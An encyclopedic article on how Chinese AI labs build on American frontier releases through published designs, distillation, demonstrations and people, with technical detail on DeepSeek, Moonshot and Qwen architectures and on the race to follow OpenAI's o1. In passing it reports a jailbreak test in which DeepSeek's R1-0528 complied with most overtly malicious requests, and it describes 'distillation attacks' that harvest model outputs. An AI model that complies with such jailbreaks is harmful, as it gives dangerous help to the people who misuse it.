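# Chinese AI developers' dependence on American frontier releases

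## The Chinese labs, and why their progress is used to judge American ones

China is the only country besides the United States with several companies working close to the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Qwen team at Alibaba. They mostly make large language models, programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Since 2023 most of these have come from three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese models have followed some months behind. How much the Chinese labs owe to the American ones is disputed. Chinese labs have built on designs that American researchers published, and American companies accuse several of them of training on the outputs of American models. Chinese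 labs have also published their own inventions, some of which American developers now use.

The dispute affects how to judge the American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, and both build it. Part of their defence is that someone else, often named as China, would build it if they did not. The strength of this defence depends on what Chinese labs would have managed without American releases to learn from.

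### The argument that others would build it anyway

In May 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen, Altman thought, someone other than Google should get there first. By July 2017, the rival in their correspondence was China. Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project. OpenAI (2024) published the 2017 exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

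Musk worried that a rival would take OpenAI's results. That gives a lab a reason to guard its work, but it doesn't show that the work would have appeared without the lab, which is the larger claim that public versions of the argument make. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, gives two reasons for building systems far beyond human ability. The systems could do good, and stopping them would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost falls every year, "the number of actors building it is rapidly increasing", and prevention would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. The three did think that developers could influence the pace, and suggested that the leading ones might agree to cap the yearly growth in capability. Altman and Brockman returned to such limits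 in November 2026, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported. In between, Altman had described AI development as a contest with China and similar states. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) summarised an op-ed in which he asked how "democratic AI" could prevail over "authoritarian AI".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, wants its Claude models to hold. It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", companies that put safety first should be among the leaders, because the leading places would otherwise go to developers who care less about it. It calls this a calculated bet, which makes sense only if powerful AI is in fact coming regardless. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote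 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic's founding idea was to make AI less dangerous across the whole industry than it would be "if we didn't exist". Amodei also argued there that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

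American officials reason similarly about the country as a whole. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said of a pause in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some of the labs' critics also measure American speed against Chinese speed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems set on racing, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the country can without losing to China.

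Anthropic has also explained Chinese progress in a way that is in tension with its own justification. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese labs have come close to American models only because of their talent, their skill at finding loopholes in American chip export controls, and their "large-scale distillation attacks", which harvest American models' outputs as training data. If that is right, the Chinese competition that makes restraint look pointless exists partly because American labs released their models. The two positions are compatible, since a dependent rival can still be dangerous and powerful AI might arrive regardless, only later. The question is then how much later it would arrive.

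### Baselines, dependent and independent

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic or OpenAI, so people use a comparison case, called a baseline, in its place. An independent baseline is one whose development the lab being judged did not affect.

Suppose a gardener fertilises one potato bed but not the next, and rain washes some of the fertiliser into the second bed. The first bed yields 10 kilograms and the second 8, so the gardener concludes that the fertiliser added 2. A third bed, out of reach of the runoff, yields 5, so the fertiliser really added 5. Only the third bed is an independent baseline, and the more fertiliser washes into the second, the more the gardener underestimates its effect.

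People use Chinese labs as the neighbouring bed for two purposes. One is timing, the question of when a capability would have existed without the lab. Let A be the date on which an American lab first reaches some level of capability, and C the date on which a Chinese lab matches it. The lag is C − A. It is tempting to read the lag as the amount by which the American lab brought the capability forward. Suppose, though, that the Chinese lab learned from the American release and would otherwise have needed a further d months. Then the capability would have arrived at C + d, and the American lab brought it forward by (C − A) + d. The lag gives the right answer only when d is zero. (If some third developer would have got there before C + d, that developer's date is the one to use.)

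There is little agreement on the size of d. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen American advances keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. That would make d about three years, but the figures don't separate the effect of chips from that of ideas, and that part of the post draws mostly on personal conversations. In principle, d could be negative, because Anthropic supports the American export controls that leave Chinese labs short of chips, and a lab slowed by those controls arrives later than it would have without them.

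How much Chinese labs depend on American releases matters for policy as well as for blame. An essay titled *America First* proposes a new statistic, the proportion of any non-American release that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". If the proportion is high, American labs that slow their public releases also slow the labs trying to catch up with them. The essay suggests that slowing releases unilaterally might then achieve nearly as much as a global agreement, and sooner. If the proportion is low, American labs that hold back mostly give up their lead.

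Whether a Chinese lab counts as independent also depends on which American lab is being judged. A Chinese company that had learned everything from Google and nothing from Anthropic would be an independent baseline for judging Anthropic, but a poor guide to what the world would be like without American AI.

The other purpose of the comparison is to judge conduct, by showing what precautions an ordinary developer takes. Anthropic draws this comparison in its own favour. According to its *2028* paper, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper also cites the US government's AI testing centre, which tried a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting past a model's refusals) on R1-0528, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The model complied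 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wrote the paper to argue for tighter controls on them, so its choice of figures is unlikely to be neutral, but selection alone does not explain a gap that large.

It is less clear whether Chinese labs are the right "ordinary developer". Google or Meta might be a fairer guess at who would have led without Anthropic. Conduct also spreads between labs, just as methods do. Amodei argues that Anthropic's practices make other companies more cautious, which would make the baseline look better than it would have been without Anthropic. The *2028* paper describes the opposite effect, in which a close race presses companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. A lab can also copy another's capabilities and keep its own safety habits, so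 the same company may be a bad baseline for timing and a tolerable one for conduct.

### The companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, in 2023. High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also runs, funds it. DeepSeek became famous outside China with its V3 model, released in December 2024, and its reasoning model R1, released a month later. V4 followed in April 2026. Soon after R1 came out, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was the only Chinese company able to make frontier or near-frontier models, compared with three to five companies in the United States.

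Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot released its flagship, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 immediately beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, at a substantially lower price. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has made its own Qwen models in many sizes since 2023. It released Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba gives away most Qwen models and keeps some of the largest to itself.

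Zhipu AI, now known internationally as Z.AI, is the oldest of the independent companies. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and state funds. Its GLM series reached GLM-5 in February 2026. Yan Junjie, formerly of the computer vision company SenseTime, founded MiniMax in Shanghai at the end of 2021, and Alibaba and Tencent later invested in it. MiniMax makes video generators as well as the M series of language models, which reached M2.5 in February 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. StepFun, also in Shanghai, is the smallest company here. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded it in 2023, and Tencent and Shanghai state investors have backed it. It released Step 3.5 Flash in February 2026.

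### How a developer makes a model

These companies and their American rivals all develop models in roughly the same stages. The first and largest is pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code, and a neural network learns to predict each token from those before it. Each wrong prediction leads to a tiny adjustment of the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions.

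In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer teaches the base model to answer questions by continuing its training on examples of questions with good answers. Human experts can write the examples, which is slow and expensive, or another model can. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a computer can check the answer or run the code. A reasoning model has learned, mainly through RL, to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. The text of those steps is its reasoning trace.

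The developer then chooses how to release the model. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, run it on their own machines and adapt it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can instead keep the weights private and sell access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way, so their customers can see what a model writes but not its internal workings.

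### Four channels from one lab to another

A frontier release is the publication of a frontier model, or of results about it, that other developers can learn from. It can help them through published methods, proof that something is possible, the model's outputs, and people. Chips are a separate matter. Chinese labs train largely on American processors, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Nvidia designs those processors, and they would exist in some form even without OpenAI or Anthropic.

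Published methods are the most obvious channel. When a paper describes a network design, a training recipe or a rule of thumb, a competent team elsewhere can skip the experiments that led to it. For example, several of Anthropic's later founders helped work out the scaling laws in 2019. These showed that language models improve predictably with more computation and data, so labs with money knew what to spend it on. American labs have since become more secretive. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

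Even if a lab keeps its methods secret, rivals learn that a goal is reachable when they see its model achieve it. Their managers and investors will then pay for attempts that looked like gambles before. Anthropic was concerned enough about this effect to delay releasing Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

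Model outputs give a rival more detail than a demonstration does. A developer can send a rival's model thousands or millions of questions and use the answers as examples in its own SFT. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. The developer needs only an account, not a paper or access to the teacher's weights. Some transfer is unintentional, because people post chatbot answers online and these end up in the data for the next round of pretraining.

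The last of the four channels is the movement of people. Researchers who have studied or worked in the United States bring back knowledge that papers omit, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a weeks-long training run from collapsing. This channel is the hardest for a lab to close, because an engineer who takes no documents to a new employer still remembers what did not work.

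## What the technical papers show: borrowed and original model designs

Published methods are the easiest of the four channels to trace, because Chinese labs release technical reports with most of their models and cite the earlier work behind each part of a design. In 2023 the labs copied one American design almost whole. By 2026 they were combining their own inventions with ideas from American companies and universities and, increasingly, from one another.

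### The LLaMA template

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version, trained only on public data, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. They judged that no earlier open model, including GLM from the Tsinghua researchers behind Zhipu, was competitive with the better models from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. So a Chinese team had trained a large open model before LLaMA, but it did not perform as well.

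LLaMA is a transformer, the kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. A transformer has many layers. Each has an attention step, in which a token gathers information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own. Touvron and colleagues made a few changes to the 2017 design and named the models they took them from.

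Meta took pre-normalization for its LLaMA models from GPT-3. This method rescales the numbers entering each step instead of those leaving it, which makes training more stable. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich published in 2019, does the rescaling with little compute by dividing a vector by its root-mean-square size. Meta took SwiGLU from Google's PaLM. In SwiGLU, which Google's Noam Shazeer developed, one part of the feed-forward step controls how much of another part passes through. Meta took rotary embeddings (RoPE) from GPT-Neo, an open model by the volunteer group EleutherAI. Attention by itself ignores word order, so RoPE rotates each token's vectors through an angle that grows with its position. A comparison of two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

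The American template that Chinese labs copied already included RoPE, a Chinese invention. Jianlin Su, then at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, published it with colleagues in 2021. Su has since co-authored Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* paper.

Chinese developers quickly adopted LLaMA's design. In April 2023, *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* described how one group had adapted Meta's models to Chinese. Within a year of LLaMA's release, Alibaba had released its first Qwen models, DeepSeek had released its first general model, DeepSeek LLM, and 01.AI, a company that the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing, had released its Yi models. All three companies pretrained their own parameters but used LLaMA's normalization, SwiGLU and RoPE. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their detailed design largely followed LLaMA. 01.AI had renamed some parts of the network, and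 it restored LLaMA's names when users noticed the match in November 2023.

All these parts were public before LLaMA. Meta added evidence that the combination worked, along with weights and code that a newcomer could check its own work against. Without LLaMA, Chinese labs would have had to test combinations themselves, which is expensive but well understood. Without the transformer, they would have been in a far worse position. Of the changes that Meta made, only pre-normalization came by way of OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. For this period, the papers show that Chinese labs borrowed heavily from Google and Meta and only a little from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that justify their work by pointing to what others would have built.

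### DeepSeek-V3, part by part

DeepSeek moved away from the LLaMA template during 2024. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a transformer that still uses RoPE and RMSNorm, but the rest of the design differs a good deal from LLaMA's.

The largest visible difference is the mixture of experts (MoE), in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, or experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold a great deal of knowledge without using all its parameters on every token. Google researchers developed this design for language models from 2017 on, and DeepSeek compares its version with GShard, a Google system. DeepSeek's version, DeepSeekMoE, divides the experts into more, smaller ones and adds shared experts that every token uses, so that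 the others are free to specialise. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer.

An MoE router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves the others untrained and the processors that hold them idle. The usual remedy, also from Google, was a training penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, an adjustable number added to its score only when the router chooses experts. Suppose a token scores 0.60 with expert A and 0.58 with expert B. If A has been overloaded, its bias might have fallen to −0.03, which lowers its score to 0.57 and sends the token to B. After each training step, the biases of busy experts go down a little and those of idle experts go up. The bias doesn't affect how much weight B's output receives, so it interferes less with learning than the penalty does.

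DeepSeek credits multi-token prediction to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. The method trains a model to predict later tokens as well as the next one, which gives it more training signal from the same text. Meta's version predicts the extra tokens in parallel, using separate output units, while DeepSeek chains the units so that each prediction builds on the one before. After training, DeepSeek can discard the extra units or keep them to draft tokens ahead, which speeds up text generation.

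V3's low-precision training was mostly an engineering achievement. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers need half the memory and in theory run twice as fast, but rounding errors can ruin the result. DeepSeek cites several earlier attempts at 8-bit training on smaller models. Its engineers found that their Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding long sums, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. They rescaled the numbers in small blocks and moved partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. On two smaller models, the training error then stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek says it was the first to validate 8-bit training on an extremely large model, which can only mean the first to publish, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how they train.

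Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower links between chips to comply with American export controls, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom code to compensate for the delays. A lab with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this work, so some of V3's originality reflects the chips DeepSeek was allowed to buy.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek's best-known invention in V3 is multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it reads and writes. It first appeared in V2, earlier in 2024.

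Each attention layer contains several heads, which make different comparisons in parallel. For every token, each head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. The head compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to values whose keys match well. A model writes one token at a time, so developers store the earlier keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token and can fill a chip's memory in a long conversation.

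Google researchers had already shrunk the cache by making heads share keys and values. DeepSeek kept separate keys and values for each head and compressed them jointly. In a slightly simplified notation, let h be the vector that represents a token when it enters the layer. The layer first multiplies it by a matrix that shortens it:

c = W₁h

The cache stores only this short vector c, the latent vector. When later tokens need the keys and values, the layer rebuilds them for all heads at once with two more matrices:

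k = W₂c and v = W₃c

Training adjusts all three matrices, so the model learns which information it can discard. Position has to be handled separately, so DeepSeek applies RoPE to an additional, very short key and caches that key next to c. Attention then proceeds as usual.

In a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 32 heads, whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, ordinary attention stores 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 98 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one H800. With a latent vector of 512 numbers and a position key of 64, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, and the same text needs about 7 gigabytes, a saving of 93%. For the real models, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a saving of up to 93.3%.

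Other companies adopted this original solution to a problem that Google had published on for years. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites it and the reinforcement learning method GRPO as two examples of DeepSeek's research taste. Epoch AI also suggests that such ideas might come from labs with little computing power because these labs have to be efficient, and a failed gamble on a small training run costs less than one on a large run.

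### What the $5.6 million covers

The cost figure in the V3 report became better known than the model's design. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 GPUs for just under two months.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
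| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips, and it includes no salaries. DeepSeek also states that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total doesn't seem to cover the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's later training, either. These omissions are large, since Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments, and that two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

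The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of carrying out a known recipe. DeepSeek paid for some of the research behind that recipe, including the development of V2, while Google, Meta and many universities paid for other parts and published the results. The figure suggests that a follower with good engineers can train a strong model on a modest cluster, but it is very weak evidence that a Chinese lab could have reached the same point cheaply without American research.

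### Kimi K2 and the Muon optimiser

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, builds directly on another Chinese lab's design. It uses DeepSeek-V3's layout, with latent attention and the same kind of MoE. Moonshot mainly made the model bigger, with about a trillion parameters. Charles's reading notes, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), list 384 experts, compared with V3's 256.

Moonshot's more original work was on the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. LLaMA's developers, like most others, used AdamW, which scales each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and reshapes the whole adjustment at once. This adjustment is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the others, and its singular values measure the strength in each.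 Muon makes all the singular values roughly equal to 1, so the model also learns from the weak directions.

Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short formula that moves each singular value s towards 1:

s → as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek, which later adopted Muon, uses the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the last steps. With these coefficients, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one step and 0.999 after two, and a value of 1 stays at 1.

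Jordan and colleagues had tried Muon on small models. To scale it up, Liu and colleagues at Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, and rescaled the adjustments so that settings chosen for AdamW would still work. At K2's size, some of the attention scores, which compare queries with keys, grew without limit and made training unstable. In *Read on Kimi-K2*, jianyuh (2025) describes Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip. When the largest score S in a head exceeds a threshold τ, the optimiser multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S). If the threshold were 100 and the score 400, both matrices would shrink by half and the score, which depends on their product, would fall to 100. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot reports that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the error.

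Muon is an American optimizer, but it did not come from a frontier lab's release. Jordan and colleagues developed it openly on small models, so anyone could have adopted it. Moonshot showed that it worked on a trillion-parameter model, and DeepSeek then cited both groups when it switched from AdamW to Muon. This line of work might have gone much the same way if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed.

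### The designs of 2026

The newest models have grown considerably, and their makers have replaced most of the attention machinery.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Attention | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Latent | AdamW |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Latent | Muon with QK-Clip |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Compressed, partly sparse | Muon |
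| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Kimi Delta and latent | Per-Head Muon |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps the transformer, DeepSeekMoE and multi-token prediction from V3 but drops latent attention. V4 merges the cached keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers merge a moderate number of tokens into each entry and use only the most relevant entries, while others merge far more and use all of them. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache of the previous model, V3.2, and about 2% of the cache of a common design that uses Google's method of sharing keys and values among heads. DeepSeek still borrows from that line of work, because all heads in V4 share the same keys and values, as Shazeer proposed in 2019.

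V4 also connects its layers in a new way that builds on another Chinese idea. In most transformers, each token's representation is a running total to which every layer adds its result. Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had widened this into several parallel streams that mix between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers. It then required the matrix that mixes the streams to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute the signal among the streams but can't amplify it.

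DeepSeek credits OpenAI once in V4's architecture section, citing its 2025 work and an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues for a small change to attention that lets a head give nearly zero weight to everything it looks at. This is a real but minor debt to an American frontier lab. DeepSeek doesn't credit Anthropic in the architecture section of either V3 or V4.

DeepSeek's next model, from September 2026, takes its central idea from a 2024 paper by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network split into two halves. Most of the input passes through only the first, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. Neighbouring layers also share their caches. The part of the cache that covers the whole text now takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first models, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs 89 megabytes.

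Moonshot handles long texts differently. Most of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains the steps that led to it. In the simplest version, each token adds an entry to the table, so new entries blur old ones. DeltaNet writes only the difference between what the table already returns and what it should return. Gated DeltaNet adds a rate at which the whole table fades. In Moonshot's version, each of the table's 128 rows fades at its own rate, so some rows can hold information across a whole document while others clear within a few tokens. Gated DeltaNet came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia. Its lead author, Songlin Yang, also co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, so at least one person worked on both designs.

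Alibaba's Qwen team started from the same American work. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three out of four layers, and Qwen3.5 does the same. The remaining layers use ordinary attention with an output gate that the team designed itself. The gate fixes a known problem in which attention heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Moonshot added this kind of gate to DeepSeek's latent attention and used the result in K3's other layers.

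K3's expert design comes from Nvidia. *LatentMoE* (2026), by Nvidia researchers, proposes shortening each token's vector before it reaches the experts and using the savings to add more experts. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls K3's version essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra and likens the compression to latent attention. Moonshot added methods to keep training stable and balance the load across 896 experts, of which each token uses 16. It also devised Attention Residuals, which let a layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. Raschka estimates that they add about 4% to training cost and 2% to running cost, for a small but consistent gain. K3 drops RoPE, the Chinese-developed position encoding used in LLaMA, and has no explicit position signal.

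By late 2026 the Chinese labs were borrowing each other's designs within months. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, Moonshot replaced latent attention with DeepSeek's newer sparse attention in 24 of the 93 layers. According to Raschka, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's Delta Attention with DeepSeek's attention methods and connections between layers. If American labs had stopped publishing in 2024, the Chinese labs would have lost some useful inputs, such as Gated DeltaNet and LatentMoE, but they would probably still have borrowed from each other.

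### Unpublished methods and undisclosed data

A citation shows that a lab used a method, but seldom whether the lab needed it. Copying RMSNorm takes less work than inventing a substitute, so even a lab that could invent one will copy it. Occasionally a lab drops a borrowed part and reports the result. Multimodal models need a component that turns images into vectors, and a common shortcut is to start from Google's SigLIP. According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the technical report, Moonshot instead trained K3's image component from scratch because the version that began with SigLIP was unstable. The new component did equally well on vision tests. This shows that Moonshot could do without this American model by 2026, but not whether it could have done so in 2023.

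Closed American labs may already have had some of the methods that a Chinese lab presents as its own. OpenAI or Anthropic might have been using something like latent attention before DeepSeek published it, in which case DeepSeek did not advance the frontier. But if DeepSeek found the method without a hint from anyone, the rediscovery would be good evidence that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American releases, and that d, the extra months such a lab would need without them, is small. A hint is hard to rule out because this kind of borrowing may leave no citation. Epoch AI points out that researchers gossip, change employers and rebuild methods from scraps of public information. It gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

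Labs can also learn more than architecture from each other. Epoch AI lists modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models among the field's most notable innovations and attributes them to OpenAI and Google. Scaling laws are not an architectural component, so counting credited components understates what OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic contributed.

The reports are least specific about training data, which is where the evidence would be if a lab had trained on the outputs of Claude or GPT. Touvron and colleagues listed every source of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens with its share, including 67% from one large collection of web pages and 4.5% from Wikipedia. DeepSeek describes V3's 14.8 trillion tokens as high-quality and diverse but gives no comparable list. Data also matters more than it did. DeepSeek writes that the post-training of V4.1-Flash, the stages after pretraining,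 involved no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline.

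## How Chinese labs followed OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, shows how much rivals can learn even from a release without a technical paper. OpenAI published the model's scores in September 2024 but kept the method secret. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released reasoning models by the end of November, and by late January 2025 DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics and explained in detail how it had done so.

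### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and opened an early version, o1-preview, to paying users the same day. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale RL taught the model to use its chain of thought, or reasoning trace, well. Its accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent thinking about each question. Developers could therefore improve a model by using more computation after pretraining, or even after release.

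o1 was a large improvement on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt, and o1 solved 74.4%. In competitive programming, GPT-4o had a Codeforces rating of 808, and o1 had a rating of 1,673. o1 also scored higher than the PhD-level experts OpenAI had recruited on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

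OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, training data or size, and it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it did not train the reasoning to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users the untrained text. It also listed competitive advantage among its reasons. But OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview as demonstrations. Rivals could see from these that the reasoning was long, used ordinary language, and often included checks and changes of approach.

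Outsiders quickly guessed part of the method. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert attributed the model to long reasoning chains and "lots of reinforcement learning". But he also described o1 as searching for a solution while the user waits, as a chess program searches through moves. Other researchers took this possibility seriously too, so labs trying to copy o1 still had several approaches to choose from.

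### Four months of Chinese releases

Moonshot was first, releasing a mathematics model called k0-math 65 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek followed four days later with R1-Lite-Preview, which showed users its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen team then released QwQ-32B-Preview with open weights. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt. The second benchmark has 500 competition problems, which are easier than those in AIME.

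| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 |
| OpenAI o1, as announced | 12 September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 |
| Moonshot k0-math | 16 November 2024 | not given | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 |
| OpenAI o1, finished version | December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 |
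| Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 |

The November models beat o1-preview, the only large version of o1 then available to the public, but they scored far below the AIME results OpenAI had already published for the full model. Moonshot put k0-math at 83% of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The developers mostly tested their own models, and their figures can be too high. For example, Alibaba reported 65.2% for QwQ on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek measured 54.5%.

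R1's result held up better. It was slightly behind o1 on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.7%) and about level in competitive programming. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release and so cannot have been in its training data, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

### R1-Zero, a model trained by RL alone

DeepSeek published its method with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly, to find out whether a model could learn to reason without examples of reasoning to imitate.

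DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but did not specify how to reason. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. It avoided using a second neural network to score the answers, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a network overrates.

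R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems at the start of training and 71.0% after thousands of steps, according to the January 2025 preprint. A later revision gives the second figure as 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common, the score was 86.7%. During training, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" was almost absent until about step 4,000 and surged after step 8,000. The model came to double-check its work more often, without being instructed to, because attempts that included checking were right more often.

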